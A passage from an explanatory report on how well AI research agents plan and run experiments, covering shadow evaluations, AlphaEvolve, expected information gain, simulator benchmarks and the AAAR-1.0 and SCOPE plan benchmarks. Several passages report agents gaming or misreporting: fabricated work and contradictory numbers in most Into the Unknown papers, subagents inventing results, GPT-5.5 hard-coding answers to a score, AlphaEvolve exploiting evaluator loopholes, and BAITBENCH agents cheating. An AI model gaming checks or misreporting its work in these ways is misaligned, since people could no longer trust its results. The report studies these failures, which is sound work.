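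The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could improve the alarm. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals it had tried do not help. But he was right to call the general conclusion "a huge leap", because six failures are weak evidence that an untried signal would also fail.

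The persona agent had planned to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training. It dropped this claim after one early test found no such effect, then used a lot of computing time to show that the negative result held for several models of different sizes. Africa suspected that the result was largely due to the small training texts, since the misbehaviour the agent was trying to produce is already hard to elicit. If that is right, adding models was the wrong response, because they would all have shared the same flaw and their agreement would have made the finding look more reliable than it was.

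In pilot runs, the team had seen agents commit too early, so it told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The persona agent budgeted 42 hours to compare three methods. After 5 hours it had settled on the first, which had shown some basic positive results, and never tried the other two. The TabPFN agent committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

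A shortage of money doesn't explain the haste, since the persona agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

### Criticism without a new design

Subagents warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found. Each agent could send its draft to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and the NeurIPS review form. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the subagents never recommended acceptance. One called the persona agent's traits "hand-picked", as Africa did, and asked how a fixed list of words could separate verbosity from topic. Another pointed out that six failed signals do not prove that no signal works.

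The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In a progress report, Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for being candid about its limitations but gave it the lowest possible grade. Even when a caveat makes a statement accurate, the experiment is no more informative. For example, a note that most of the tests used artificial changes doesn't help a hospital find out whether the alarm works on its patients.

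Part of the problem was that the agents gave similar weight to the fatal flaws and the many minor complaints in the AI reviews. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

After scoring 3 out of 10 in its first review, the persona agent did run several stronger experiments. One compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the agent dropped its headline claim when the rival performed equally well. On its last day, it spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. These experiments were sensible but would have been more useful in the first two days.

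Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing good research. If so, developers could use model reviews as a training signal. But the evidence for that ability is thin, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The self-reviews were also too mild, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

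### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To test whether the problem came from OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, the team reran the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex. The run used the "ultra" setting, in which several agents share the work. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its draft and the scaffold sent the agent back to work.

This agent, by contrast, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses before it began larger tests of a promising candidate. Its experiments were again underpowered, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Since one TabPFN agent ran short of money and the other had more than half its credit left, a bigger budget alone would probably not have helped.

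GPT-5.6 Sol did choose better data than Opus 4.8, which had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It found and used a dataset with real ones. It also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result plainly. Kirgis and colleagues judged that the paper made no new contribution, but they give no score from Nguyen, so the repeat is weaker evidence than the two main runs.

### Would a stricter scaffold have helped?

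Cong Lu, who helped create The AI Scientist and now works at the US start-up Recursive Superintelligence, thinks the agents had too few guardrails. In a *Nature* news story from August 2026, available in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Lu argues that a more restrictive scaffold, like The AI Scientist's, would easily solve some of the problems. When the forecasters were asked whether a better scaffold could have rescued a failed run, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

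Lu is probably right about some of the failures. The AI Scientist has a rule to keep experimenting until the computing budget runs out. A similar rule would stop an agent from finishing early with most of its money unspent. A program could also enforce a page limit, or a minimum exploration time that no subagent can waive.

It is harder to write a rule for choosing data that would test the claim. The AI Scientist had the stricter scaffold, but its submitted papers still fell short of main-conference standard. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, to improve their scaffold using the pilot runs. It made broad changes based on a single run, the same kind of mistake the research agents had made, and did not fix the underlying problems.

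A bug in OpenClaw forced the team's software to restart the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the persona run. The agent lost some of its working context each time. The team doubts that this mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts.

The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others faulty reasoning, and others a tendency to stick to an early belief. The remedy depends on the cause. An agent that is stuck on an early belief might do better if it handed the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The agents could have done this at any time, but rarely did.

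### How far two papers can go

Two questions from one field are a very small sample. Both graders knew that an AI system had written the paper, and both are coauthors of the evaluation. They had also answered the question themselves and may have preferred their own approach. The core team is openly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and says this could have influenced its choices. It published the reviews, the survey responses, and the logs of the run whose original paper is now public, so that others can check.

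The study also lacks a human baseline. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing time, and nobody gave a human researcher the same question with six days and $3,000. A good doctoral student might have failed too, so it is hard to use the scores to compare models with people. The missing baseline matters less for the specific flaws, because a competent researcher does not need months to see that a word list is a poor measure of personality. The team also required the agents to write a paper and gave them no way to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

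Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. They told groups of ordinary coding agents to make progress in areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review, and the part the researchers had checked contained no major scientific error. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did poorly on the TabPFN question.

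The warning about dates is fair, but the results are mostly theoretical. The laboratory experiments the agents proposed remain untested, so the work provides little evidence about whether models can plan experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues have announced follow-ups with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Fable 5 is awkward to test this way because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The team is still seeking access to it for these tests.

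*Into the Unknown* (October 2026), by a different team, is the most similar newer test. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished direction for follow-up work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields from plasma physics to computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

That supports the sceptics' conclusion and extends it beyond machine learning, but it undermines their claim that models run experiments well, because 114 of the papers failed an integrity check. Most often, these papers described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such problems in their agents' final papers, although subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had been told to double-check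 its subagents' work, caught all five.

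## The case that it depends on how cheaply results can be checked

In 2026, research agents failed to write sound papers while other systems built on similar models solved open problems in mathematics. People who hold the third view think both results are explained by how easily the work can be checked. A system that searches for a mathematical object can test each attempt within seconds, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations got a reliable assessment only at the end, from an expert.

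Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, apply the argument to medicine. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate takes almost no time or effort, so a system can generate many and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and an agent may have to learn from a few noisy results spread over months. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Fang and colleagues consider the evidence for a full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "often anecdotal". They propose that scientists choose the experiments while the AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses against the results.

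If one plan in a hundred works, a system that can try 500 independent plans has about a 99% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.99^{500}$), while a laboratory that can afford only five trials has about a 5% chance. To reach 99%, the laboratory would need about 60% of its plans to work. Cheap checking therefore makes up for bad planning, provided that the check detects successes.

### Search with an automatic score

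AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of program search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works:

1. A person writes an evaluator, a program that runs any candidate and returns a score.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
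4. The high scorers become the starting material for the next round.

One possible task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four lines. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden loop. The candidate programs usually search for a good arrangement of lines within a fixed time, say 100 seconds, so a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of possibilities.

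Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, and on one of the easier problems a small model beat the published record at a cost of a few dollars. The method has since spread well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs and a 30% cut in errors when detecting genetic variants, both improvements that a program could measure.

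The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the same idea to machine learning in a project called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for about five minutes and measures how well the model predicts new text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to a score that is "scalar and unambiguous".

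These successes may not mean that models choose experiments well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the same training task, running each three times with 24 hours of computing per run. The score started at 0.991, and lower was better. Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the code, reached an average of 0.9770. TPE, a statistical algorithm from 2011 that could change only 14 settings, reached 0.9768, which is a tie given the variation between runs. Two methods that used a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to choose those 14 settings did worse than random choice. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical optimiser proposed every trial and Opus 4.6 could revise about 30% of them.

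Even with fast, exact feedback, the model's choices were about as good as those of an old algorithm with no knowledge of neural networks. That fits the third view. The loop works because a bad trial wastes only five minutes, and it would probably still work with a fairly poor planner.

Formal proof offers an even better check. Google (2026) announced in August that teams of agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proof runs to more than 40 pages and was verified by the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so agents can work on a long argument for days without any risk that a persuasive but false step survives.

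### Choosing one experiment at a time

If trials are expensive, a planner can't try everything and has to decide what to run first. It can often do better by choosing each experiment after seeing the last result than by fixing the whole list in advance. To choose well, it needs a way to compare experiments before running them.

Expected information gain is how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. The statistician Dennis Lindley set out the idea in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. The formula is

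$$\text{EIG}(d) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid d)}\big[\,H[p(\theta \mid y, d)]\,\big]$$

where $d$ is the experiment, $\theta$ is the true hypothesis and $y$ is the result. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: $H[p] = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The formula takes the uncertainty before the experiment and subtracts the average uncertainty left afterwards, weighting each possible result by its probability. The benchmark BoxingGym uses this measure to score experiments that language models choose.

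The question-answering team from earlier compared a new method, which called the language model three times per question, with an old one that called it once. The new method won by five points. Either its rewriting and checking steps caused the gain or the extra computation did, and the team considers these equally likely. The team can run only one experiment now, either repeating the comparison on new questions or running the control, which gives the old method three calls as well.

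| Experiment | Chance that the new method wins if its steps caused the gain | Chance that it wins if extra computation caused the gain | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat on new questions | 90% | 80% | 0.014 bits |
| Control with equal calls | 90% | 10% | 0.531 bits |

With the control, the probability that the new method's steps caused the gain rises from 50% to 90% if the method wins and falls to 10% if it doesn't. The remaining entropy is 0.469 bits either way, so the control provides $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits of information.

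The new method wins the repeat 85% of the time on average. A win moves the probability only from 50% to 53%, which leaves 0.998 bits of uncertainty. A loss moves it to 33%, which leaves 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.85 \times 0.998 + 0.15 \times 0.918 \approx 0.986$ bits, so the gain is about 0.014 bits. The control is about 37 times as informative, because the two hypotheses predict different results for it.

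Suppose the team makes the poor choice and runs the repeat first. The new method wins, and the team is now 53% confident that the method's steps caused the gain. It recalculates the expected information gain, finds that the control is still the better experiment, and runs it. This time the advantage disappears. The probability that extra computation caused the gain is now 89%, compared with 90% if the team had started with the control. The mistake added one experiment but barely changed the conclusion. The extra experiment hardly matters if it takes five minutes, but in biology it might delay the result by three months.

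The repair works only if the planner knows what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose the team overlooks the difference in computation when planning the repeat and wrongly believes the new method would win only 10% of the time if its steps did nothing. Each win then multiplies the odds in favour of the steps by nine, so after three wins the team is 99.9% sure that the steps help. But if extra computation is the real cause, the method will still win three times in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Running more experiments then makes the team more confident in the wrong answer. The persona agent's repeated negative result in the shadow evaluation may be an example of this.

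The true explanation may also be missing from the list, in which case the formula will still recommend an experiment and the planner will still end up favouring a wrong hypothesis. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) points out that automated discovery systems have no verifiable way to stop when their set of hypotheses is inadequate.

### Designs scored by a simulator

Simulators are a useful middle case, since they answer scientific questions at the speed of program search. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) contains 520 tasks in 14 fields, from drug dosing to optical coatings. Each task gives numerical targets, the model proposes a design, and a simulator determines whether the design meets them. The model designs from scratch in half the tasks and modifies an existing design in the rest. The easiest tasks have one target with a 30% tolerance, and the hardest have all the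 targets for that field with a 15% tolerance.

In March 2026 van Dijk and Vrkic tested seven models. Far more of the models' replies had the correct format than met the targets. In a dosing task, for instance, "500 mg every eight hours" has the right format and looks plausible, but it fails if the simulated concentration in the blood is too high. Models often correctly predict that a higher dose will raise the peak concentration but cannot calculate which dose will produce a given peak. The problem was worse when they designed controllers, the devices that hold a machine at a set speed or temperature. No model got more than 8.3% of those tasks right at the first attempt. Anyone who judged these designs only by reading them would probably have overrated the models, and experimental plans that nobody runs carry the same risk.

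The models did much better when they got feedback after each attempt on which targets they had missed and by how much. The table shows, for five of the seven models, the share of tasks solved when starting from nothing, in the ten fields where van Dijk and Vrkic could compare all seven.

| Model | One design | Up to 5 rounds, best of three attempts | Up to 20 rounds, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
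| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6% | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 65.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 66.5% | 71.5% |

Part of this improvement comes from having more tries. A task counted as solved if any design in any round met the targets, and a model in the middle column could submit up to 15 designs. A fair control would give the model the same number of tries without feedback.

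All the models had the same number of tries, so extra tries can't as easily explain why their rankings changed. Van Dijk and Vrkic conclude that producing a good first design and using feedback over many rounds are separate abilities. Sonnet 4.5 was best at the first attempt and Opus 4.6 was best after 20 rounds, though both leads are small enough to be luck. A better example is Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6, which started about one point apart and finished 11 points apart. Luck alone would not easily produce a gap that large on 200 tasks, although seven models make many possible pairs, so finding one such gap is less surprising. The conclusion is probably right, and it means that a test of first plans alone could pick the wrong model for a long project.

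Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. After that, the models tended to adjust a failing design slightly instead of trying a different one. All seven also scored 1 to 11 points lower over 20 rounds when they began with an existing design. Van Dijk and Vrkic think the models got stuck on the starting designs, though the tasks with starting designs also had different targets from those without. If they are right, a poor first choice is harder to repair in practice than in the two-hypothesis example, even with an exact score after every round.

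Simulators that are easy to run can also improve the planner. Van Dijk and Vrkic trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, with simulator scores as the reward. Its first-attempt success rate rose from 24% to 36% on drug dosing and from 42% to 59% on changing molecules to fit a protein.

These models are several versions old, so the percentages are probably too low for current ones. The tasks also differ from experimental planning because the benchmark supplies the targets and the test, while a researcher who wants to know whether a claim is true has to invent both.

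### When the test is slow

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, offers some support for the third view. It counts only nine systems that complete the whole discovery loop. In seven of them, a program or other mechanical check decides whether a result is good. Only one, CAMEO, had outside validation from physical experiments, and it is a system for optimising materials from 2020, before today's language models. The count shows where developers have managed to build such loops, but they naturally start where checking is easy, so it is weaker evidence of how well models would plan elsewhere.

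Agents can also learn from slow experiments. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers, short DNA strands meant to stick to one chosen target. A test against several targets showed that the designs also stuck to the wrong ones. The agents worked out why from the raw sequencing data and restored selectivity by switching to other families of structures. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed to make this kind of repair. Feedback was slow in the aptamer study, but each round measured many designs together, so the number of rounds may matter less than how much agents can learn from each one.

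In *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), the French biotechnology company Owkin tested agents on finding the genes behind a biological effect. Agents that saw the results of each round found 166–185% more of the relevant genes than random selection did. But random selection is a weak baseline. The agents had read a lot about genes in training, and this comparison can't separate what they already knew from what they learned from the results.

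Automation can speed up measurement without speeding up the verification of results. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials, works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In 2023 its team reported making dozens of new materials in days. Outside researchers then asked whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. The robots could heat and scan a powder overnight, but outside experts needed much longer to check whether the material was new.

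### Choosing what to score

The shadow evaluations don't fit easily with a simple version of the third view. Machine learning experiments are cheap and fast, and the agents ran hundreds of them. The persona agent's word-list score was also automatic and exact, but the agents still produced bad papers. A fast score helps only if someone has chosen one that measures the right thing.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on that choice. They asked agents to write a program that finds which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript and divides the transcript by verse. Each agent had an hour or 30 experiments, whichever came first, to lower an error score on 258 recordings. Over three runs each, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 0.0071 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 0.0783, so GPT-5.5 seemed ten times better.

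Much of that lead came from memorised answers. GPT-5.5's programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Opus 4.8's contained none. The instructions did not forbid this, and the scoring program made it easy by printing the correct answer after each mistake and testing the agents on the same recordings they were working on.

The team then redesigned the test. It held back 107 recordings, hid the correct answers, told the agents about the held-back data and kept the runs from seeing each other's files. GPT-5.5 stopped memorising. On the new recordings, its programs made fewer errors than Opus 4.8's in finding and dividing verses (0.085 against 0.121), though one of them mistook ordinary speech for recitation. The team changed four things at once, so it can't tell which mattered most.

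The best program now runs in the team's app, where it replaced one that people had developed over months. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe it as about ten times better, with an error of 0.079 against 0.760. But 0.5 of the old program's error came from a single recording misclassified as recitation. Without that error, the new program is about three times better, which is still a good result for an hour's work. The agents wrote it only after people had fixed the experimental design.

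Held-back data does not catch every fault. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes shortcuts that also work on held-back questions, such as giving the most frequent answer in a set of mathematics problems. It uses the term "overfitting tax" for a related problem with search. The more candidates a system ranks with an imperfect score, the more likely the score is to overrate the winner. This limits the earlier calculation about 500 plans. If one plan in a hundred works and two others pass the check without working, about two thirds of the plans that pass will be false successes, however many plans the system tries.

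Telling agents to be careful is not a dependable solution. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and told agents not to count any improvement that relied on one. Requiring the agents to reflect on validity in their experiment logs did not consistently reduce cheating, although each setting had only two runs.

Scores can mislead in mathematics too. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes, for example when an evaluator was supposed to ensure that a function was never negative but checked it at only some points. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, where the user had to watch for perfect scores that only reflected weak tests.

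A score can also be correct but unhelpful. One of the 67 problems is to find how many cylinders can all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for cylinders that almost touch, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, partly because of the advice the expert gave it. People therefore did much of the planning in these projects before the search began.

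Even a formal proof has this weakness. Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one they meant, because a model can misread the question. According to InfoQ (2026), Google DeepMind's developers found that their mathematics agent, Aletheia, tended to misread ambiguous questions in whatever way made them easiest to answer.

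## How generated plans compare with experts' plans

The shadow evaluations covered only two questions, and an expert had to grade each paper. Finding out how models' plans usually compare with experts' takes many more papers and a way to score plans without an expert grading each one. AAAR-1.0 (Lou and colleagues, final version published at ICML 2025) and SCOPE (Liu and colleagues, released August 2026) are machine learning benchmarks that provide both. In each, a model reads about a method from a published paper, but not the paper's experiments, and proposes its own. A model judge then compares the proposal with the paper's reference plan.

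On AAAR-1.0, models left out more than half of the experts' experiments. On SCOPE, the best model in a newer set planned much the same kinds of experiments as the experts but often chose different datasets and baselines. Judging how many of these differences are mistakes is harder.

### Reference plans from 100 papers

Lou and colleagues collected more than 10,000 AI papers from 2018 to 2023, all of which had appeared at well-known conferences. They recruited ten senior doctoral students who had published at leading venues, had more than four years of research experience and often reviewed for conferences. The students bid for the papers that interested them, and each took ten, which made 100 papers in total. They then built the reference plans as follows:

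1. One expert read the whole paper and marked its key experiments, leaving out minor ones such as extra analyses in the appendix.
2. For each experiment, the expert wrote down what it did and why the researchers ran it.
3. A second expert checked whether the list was complete, whether the summaries covered the important details and whether the reasons made sense.
4. The first expert accepted each comment or argued against it, and the two went on until they agreed.

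The finished plans contain 5.7 experiments on average and 13 at most, each described in about 34 words. One paper studies how a language model transfers skills from one language to another. Its plan includes a control for shared vocabulary, which tests the model on languages that share many words but order them differently.

The models saw only the text before the first experiment, usually the abstract, introduction and method. GPT-4 deleted any sentence that seemed to reveal the experiments, about 10% of the total. The remaining text averaged 4,288 words, but Lou and colleagues cut it off at 2,000 words for open-weight models and 3,000 for closed ones, which are available only through their developers' services. These limits probably lowered the models' scores somewhat, because when the team varied the input length, plans improved up to about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models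 read) before levelling off.

### Counting matches

To compare two lists of experiments, the judge takes each experiment from one list and decides whether a reader could infer it from the other list. This relation is called entailment. The judge does this in both directions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e(p_i, G) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(g_j, P)$$

Here $P$ is the generated plan, with experiments $p_1$ to $p_m$, and $G$ is the reference plan, with experiments $g_1$ to $g_n$. The value of $e$ is 1 if the experiment follows from the other plan and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is the share of the model's experiments that are also in the experts' plan, and recall is the share of the experts' experiments that are also in the model's plan. The F1 score combines them as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$,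 which is low if either is low.

Suppose the question-answering team has published a paper with four experiments, and a model that has read only the description of the method proposes five.

| Experiment | In the paper | In the model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the new method with the old one | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the rewriting step | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the checking step | Yes | No |
| Break accuracy down by type of question | Yes | No |
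| Give the old method three model calls per question | No | Yes |
| Repeat the comparison on medical questions | No | Yes |
| Visualise the language model's internal activity | No | Yes |

The model found two of the four published experiments, so recall is 50%. Two of its five proposals match, so precision is 40%, and F1 is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 / 0.9 \approx 44\%$.

The model's score rightly falls because its plan omitted a test of the checking step. The score also falls because the model proposed giving the old method three calls, even though the published plan needs that control to be sound. The model gets no more credit for this control than for the visualisation.

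Long lists also score badly. If the model adds ten more proposals and one of them matches the missing ablation, recall rises to 75%, but precision drops to 3 in 15, or 20%, and F1 falls to 32%. That score is reasonable if someone has to run every proposal, but too low if a researcher will pick the three best and ignore the rest.

### What the scores were

The best F1 score on the AAAR-1.0 benchmark was about 30%, and the highest recall was 42%, so even the model with the most complete plans missed 58% of the experts' experiments on average. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025.

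Models can earn similar scores with very different plans. Lou and colleagues report that GPT-4o proposed 37% of the experts' experiments (recall), and 22% of its proposals matched one of theirs (precision). InternVL2-26B, an open-weight model that also reads images, proposed only 15% of the experts' experiments, but 40% of its proposals matched. Their F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, were 25.0% and 24.3%. Closed models generally proposed more experiments than open ones, which raises recall but lowers precision. A researcher who wants ideas would probably prefer GPT-4o's longer lists, while one with money for only two experiments might prefer InternVL2-26B's higher precision.

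Some published figures for the same benchmark are much higher because the first version used a different metric. That metric used a small language model, SentenceBERT, to turn each description of an experiment into a list of numbers, then measured its similarity to the closest description in the other plan. The team's conference slides, *AAAR*, give an example with five proposed experiments and three reference experiments. The closest proposals to the three reference experiments have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, so recall is their average, 0.7, and F1 is 0.65. With the later metric, recall is 0.67 if the judge finds two of the three reference experiments among the proposals.

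Scoring by similarity gives plans partial credit just for being on the same topic. "Remove the rewriting step" and "remove the checking step" are worded almost identically but test different things. Even five sentences picked at random from the paper scored 21%.

The change of metric also changed the ranking of the models. Under the old metric, GPT-4o came first with 53.0% and InternVL2-26B was more than 12 points behind. Under entailment, the gap between them was less than one point. Showing GPT-4o the paper's figures lowered its score by about three points under the old metric and raised it by 0.4 under entailment, a gain too small to mean much. Entailment is the better metric, but when the choice of metric affects the results this much, a small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence of which one plans better.

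### Experiments missing from the reference plans

Lou and colleagues had senior doctoral students rate the unmatched proposals from three models. The students saw the proposals next to the experts' list and graded each one as necessary, optional or unrelated. An experiment was necessary if reviewers would very likely reject the paper without it, optional if it would be useful but nobody would insist on it, and unrelated if the paper could do without it entirely. Suggestions that were too general, such as "an ablation study" with no details, also counted as unrelated. Two students rated the proposals for each paper, and a third settled disagreements.

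The published examples include one of each:

| Paper | The model's extra experiment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia | Test models on the dataset without training them on it first | Necessary |
| MetaMath, a method for generating mathematics training questions | Vary the wording of the questions and see whether accuracy changes | Optional |
| A study of whether language models can correct their own reasoning | Visualise the models' internal representations or attention | Unrelated |

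*AAAR* calls some of the models' extra experiments "really helpful" and suggests using them alongside the experts' own. However, the paper's summary describes the models' experiments as more varied than people's but often trivial, infeasible or off the point.

The experts' list for WiCE already included the experiment in the "necessary" example. The second item on the list is to test existing models on the dataset without fine-tuning (further training) on it. The model's version includes a reason, to see whether training on older datasets carries over, but the experiment is essentially the same. The judge seems to have missed this match. If it often missed matches, the models' precision was better than the scores suggest, but there is also less evidence that models propose important experiments that experts overlook, since some of the "new" ones would already be on the experts' lists.

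By definition, reviewers should have rejected any paper that was missing a "necessary" experiment, yet conferences had accepted the papers in the benchmark. Where such an experiment really was missing, the reviewers may have overlooked a serious gap, or the students may have been too strict. To separate these explanations, the team could have mixed some of the experts' experiments with the models' and had students rate them without knowing which were which. If the students had rated only half of the experts' experiments as necessary, a low rate for the models would have been weaker evidence that their plans were worse than the experts'.

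### Scoring the parts of a plan separately

SCOPE deals with some of these problems by scoring quality as well as agreement. Liu and colleagues started from about 5,200 papers from three leading conferences and kept the 300 whose code was most popular on GitHub. These cover 19 areas of machine learning. A language model extracted the method and the experiments from each paper, and a second model checked the result. Experts designed the original experiments, but unlike in AAAR-1.0, no expert wrote the reference plans, so they could contain extraction errors.

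The planner gets much more help than in AAAR-1.0. It receives the research questions, the related work, any constraints, and a module-by-module description of the method. It must then write a full plan, with sources for the datasets and baselines and step-by-step instructions for each experiment.

GPT-5.2 judged each plan, giving it six scores from 0 to 5. Three were for the choice of main experiments, ablations and supplementary analyses, and three for the datasets, baselines and metrics. A fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset, set the affected score to zero. The table shows the results for models without web search.

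| Model | Choice of experiments (of 15) | Datasets, baselines, metrics (of 15) | Total (of 30) | Plans with a fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 18.62 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 18.22 | 1.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 15.62 | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 13.92 | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.8 | 5.3 | 13.05 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.2 | 5.5 | 12.65 | 3.3% |
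| Grok-4 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 12.55 | 5.3% |

These totals average 14.95. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 14.81, which also includes the runs with web search and two specialised research tools. They conclude that most models cannot directly produce high-quality plans, and note that even the best one scored more than 11 points below the maximum.

That comparison makes the models look worse than they were. The scoring rules give a plan 4 on each scale if it fully matches the published one and 5 if it improves on it, so the published plan itself would get about 24, not 30. On the choice of experiments alone, it would get 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11.8. By this judge's scores, the best model of late 2025 was already about as good as the published papers at choosing what kinds of experiment to run, though it did better than they did on supplementary analyses (4.62) and worse on the main experiment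 (3.19).

The ablation scores are less impressive than they look, because the method description given to the planner already lists the modules. The planner can write a decent set of ablations by removing them one at a time. A researcher with a new method has to identify its modules first, though most researchers already know what they are.

Every model scored lower on datasets, baselines and metrics than on the choice of experiments. Without search, the averages were 5.9 and 9.1 out of 15, and no model averaged as high as 3 out of 5 on datasets, baselines or metrics. Liu and colleagues call this the core bottleneck.

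Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules. The judge ignores dataset names when it scores the choice of experiments, so this half of the score mostly measures whether the plan makes sense. For example, a model loses no points for picking S3DIS when the paper used ScanNet++, since both are collections of 3D scans of indoor spaces. The other half scores the choice of datasets. A plan that misses every key dataset, meaning one that the paper used in its main experiment and in at least two others, gets at most 1 out of 5, even if its alternatives suit the task. This half therefore mostly measures whether the plan agrees with the paper.

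Agreement on datasets has some value. Researchers in a subfield tend to use the same few datasets so that they can compare their results with earlier ones, and a planner who picks an unusual dataset loses that comparison. Someone from outside the subfield would often make the same mistake. But a score of 1 is severe for a suitable alternative, and the gap between the two halves would probably shrink if the judge gave full credit for good substitutes.

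The judge also penalised some omissions that the instructions may have required. The papers date from 2025, and the instructions barred the models from proposing any dataset or baseline that first appeared that year. If a paper compared its method with a baseline from early 2025, a model that followed the instructions could not propose that baseline.

### Why search did not help

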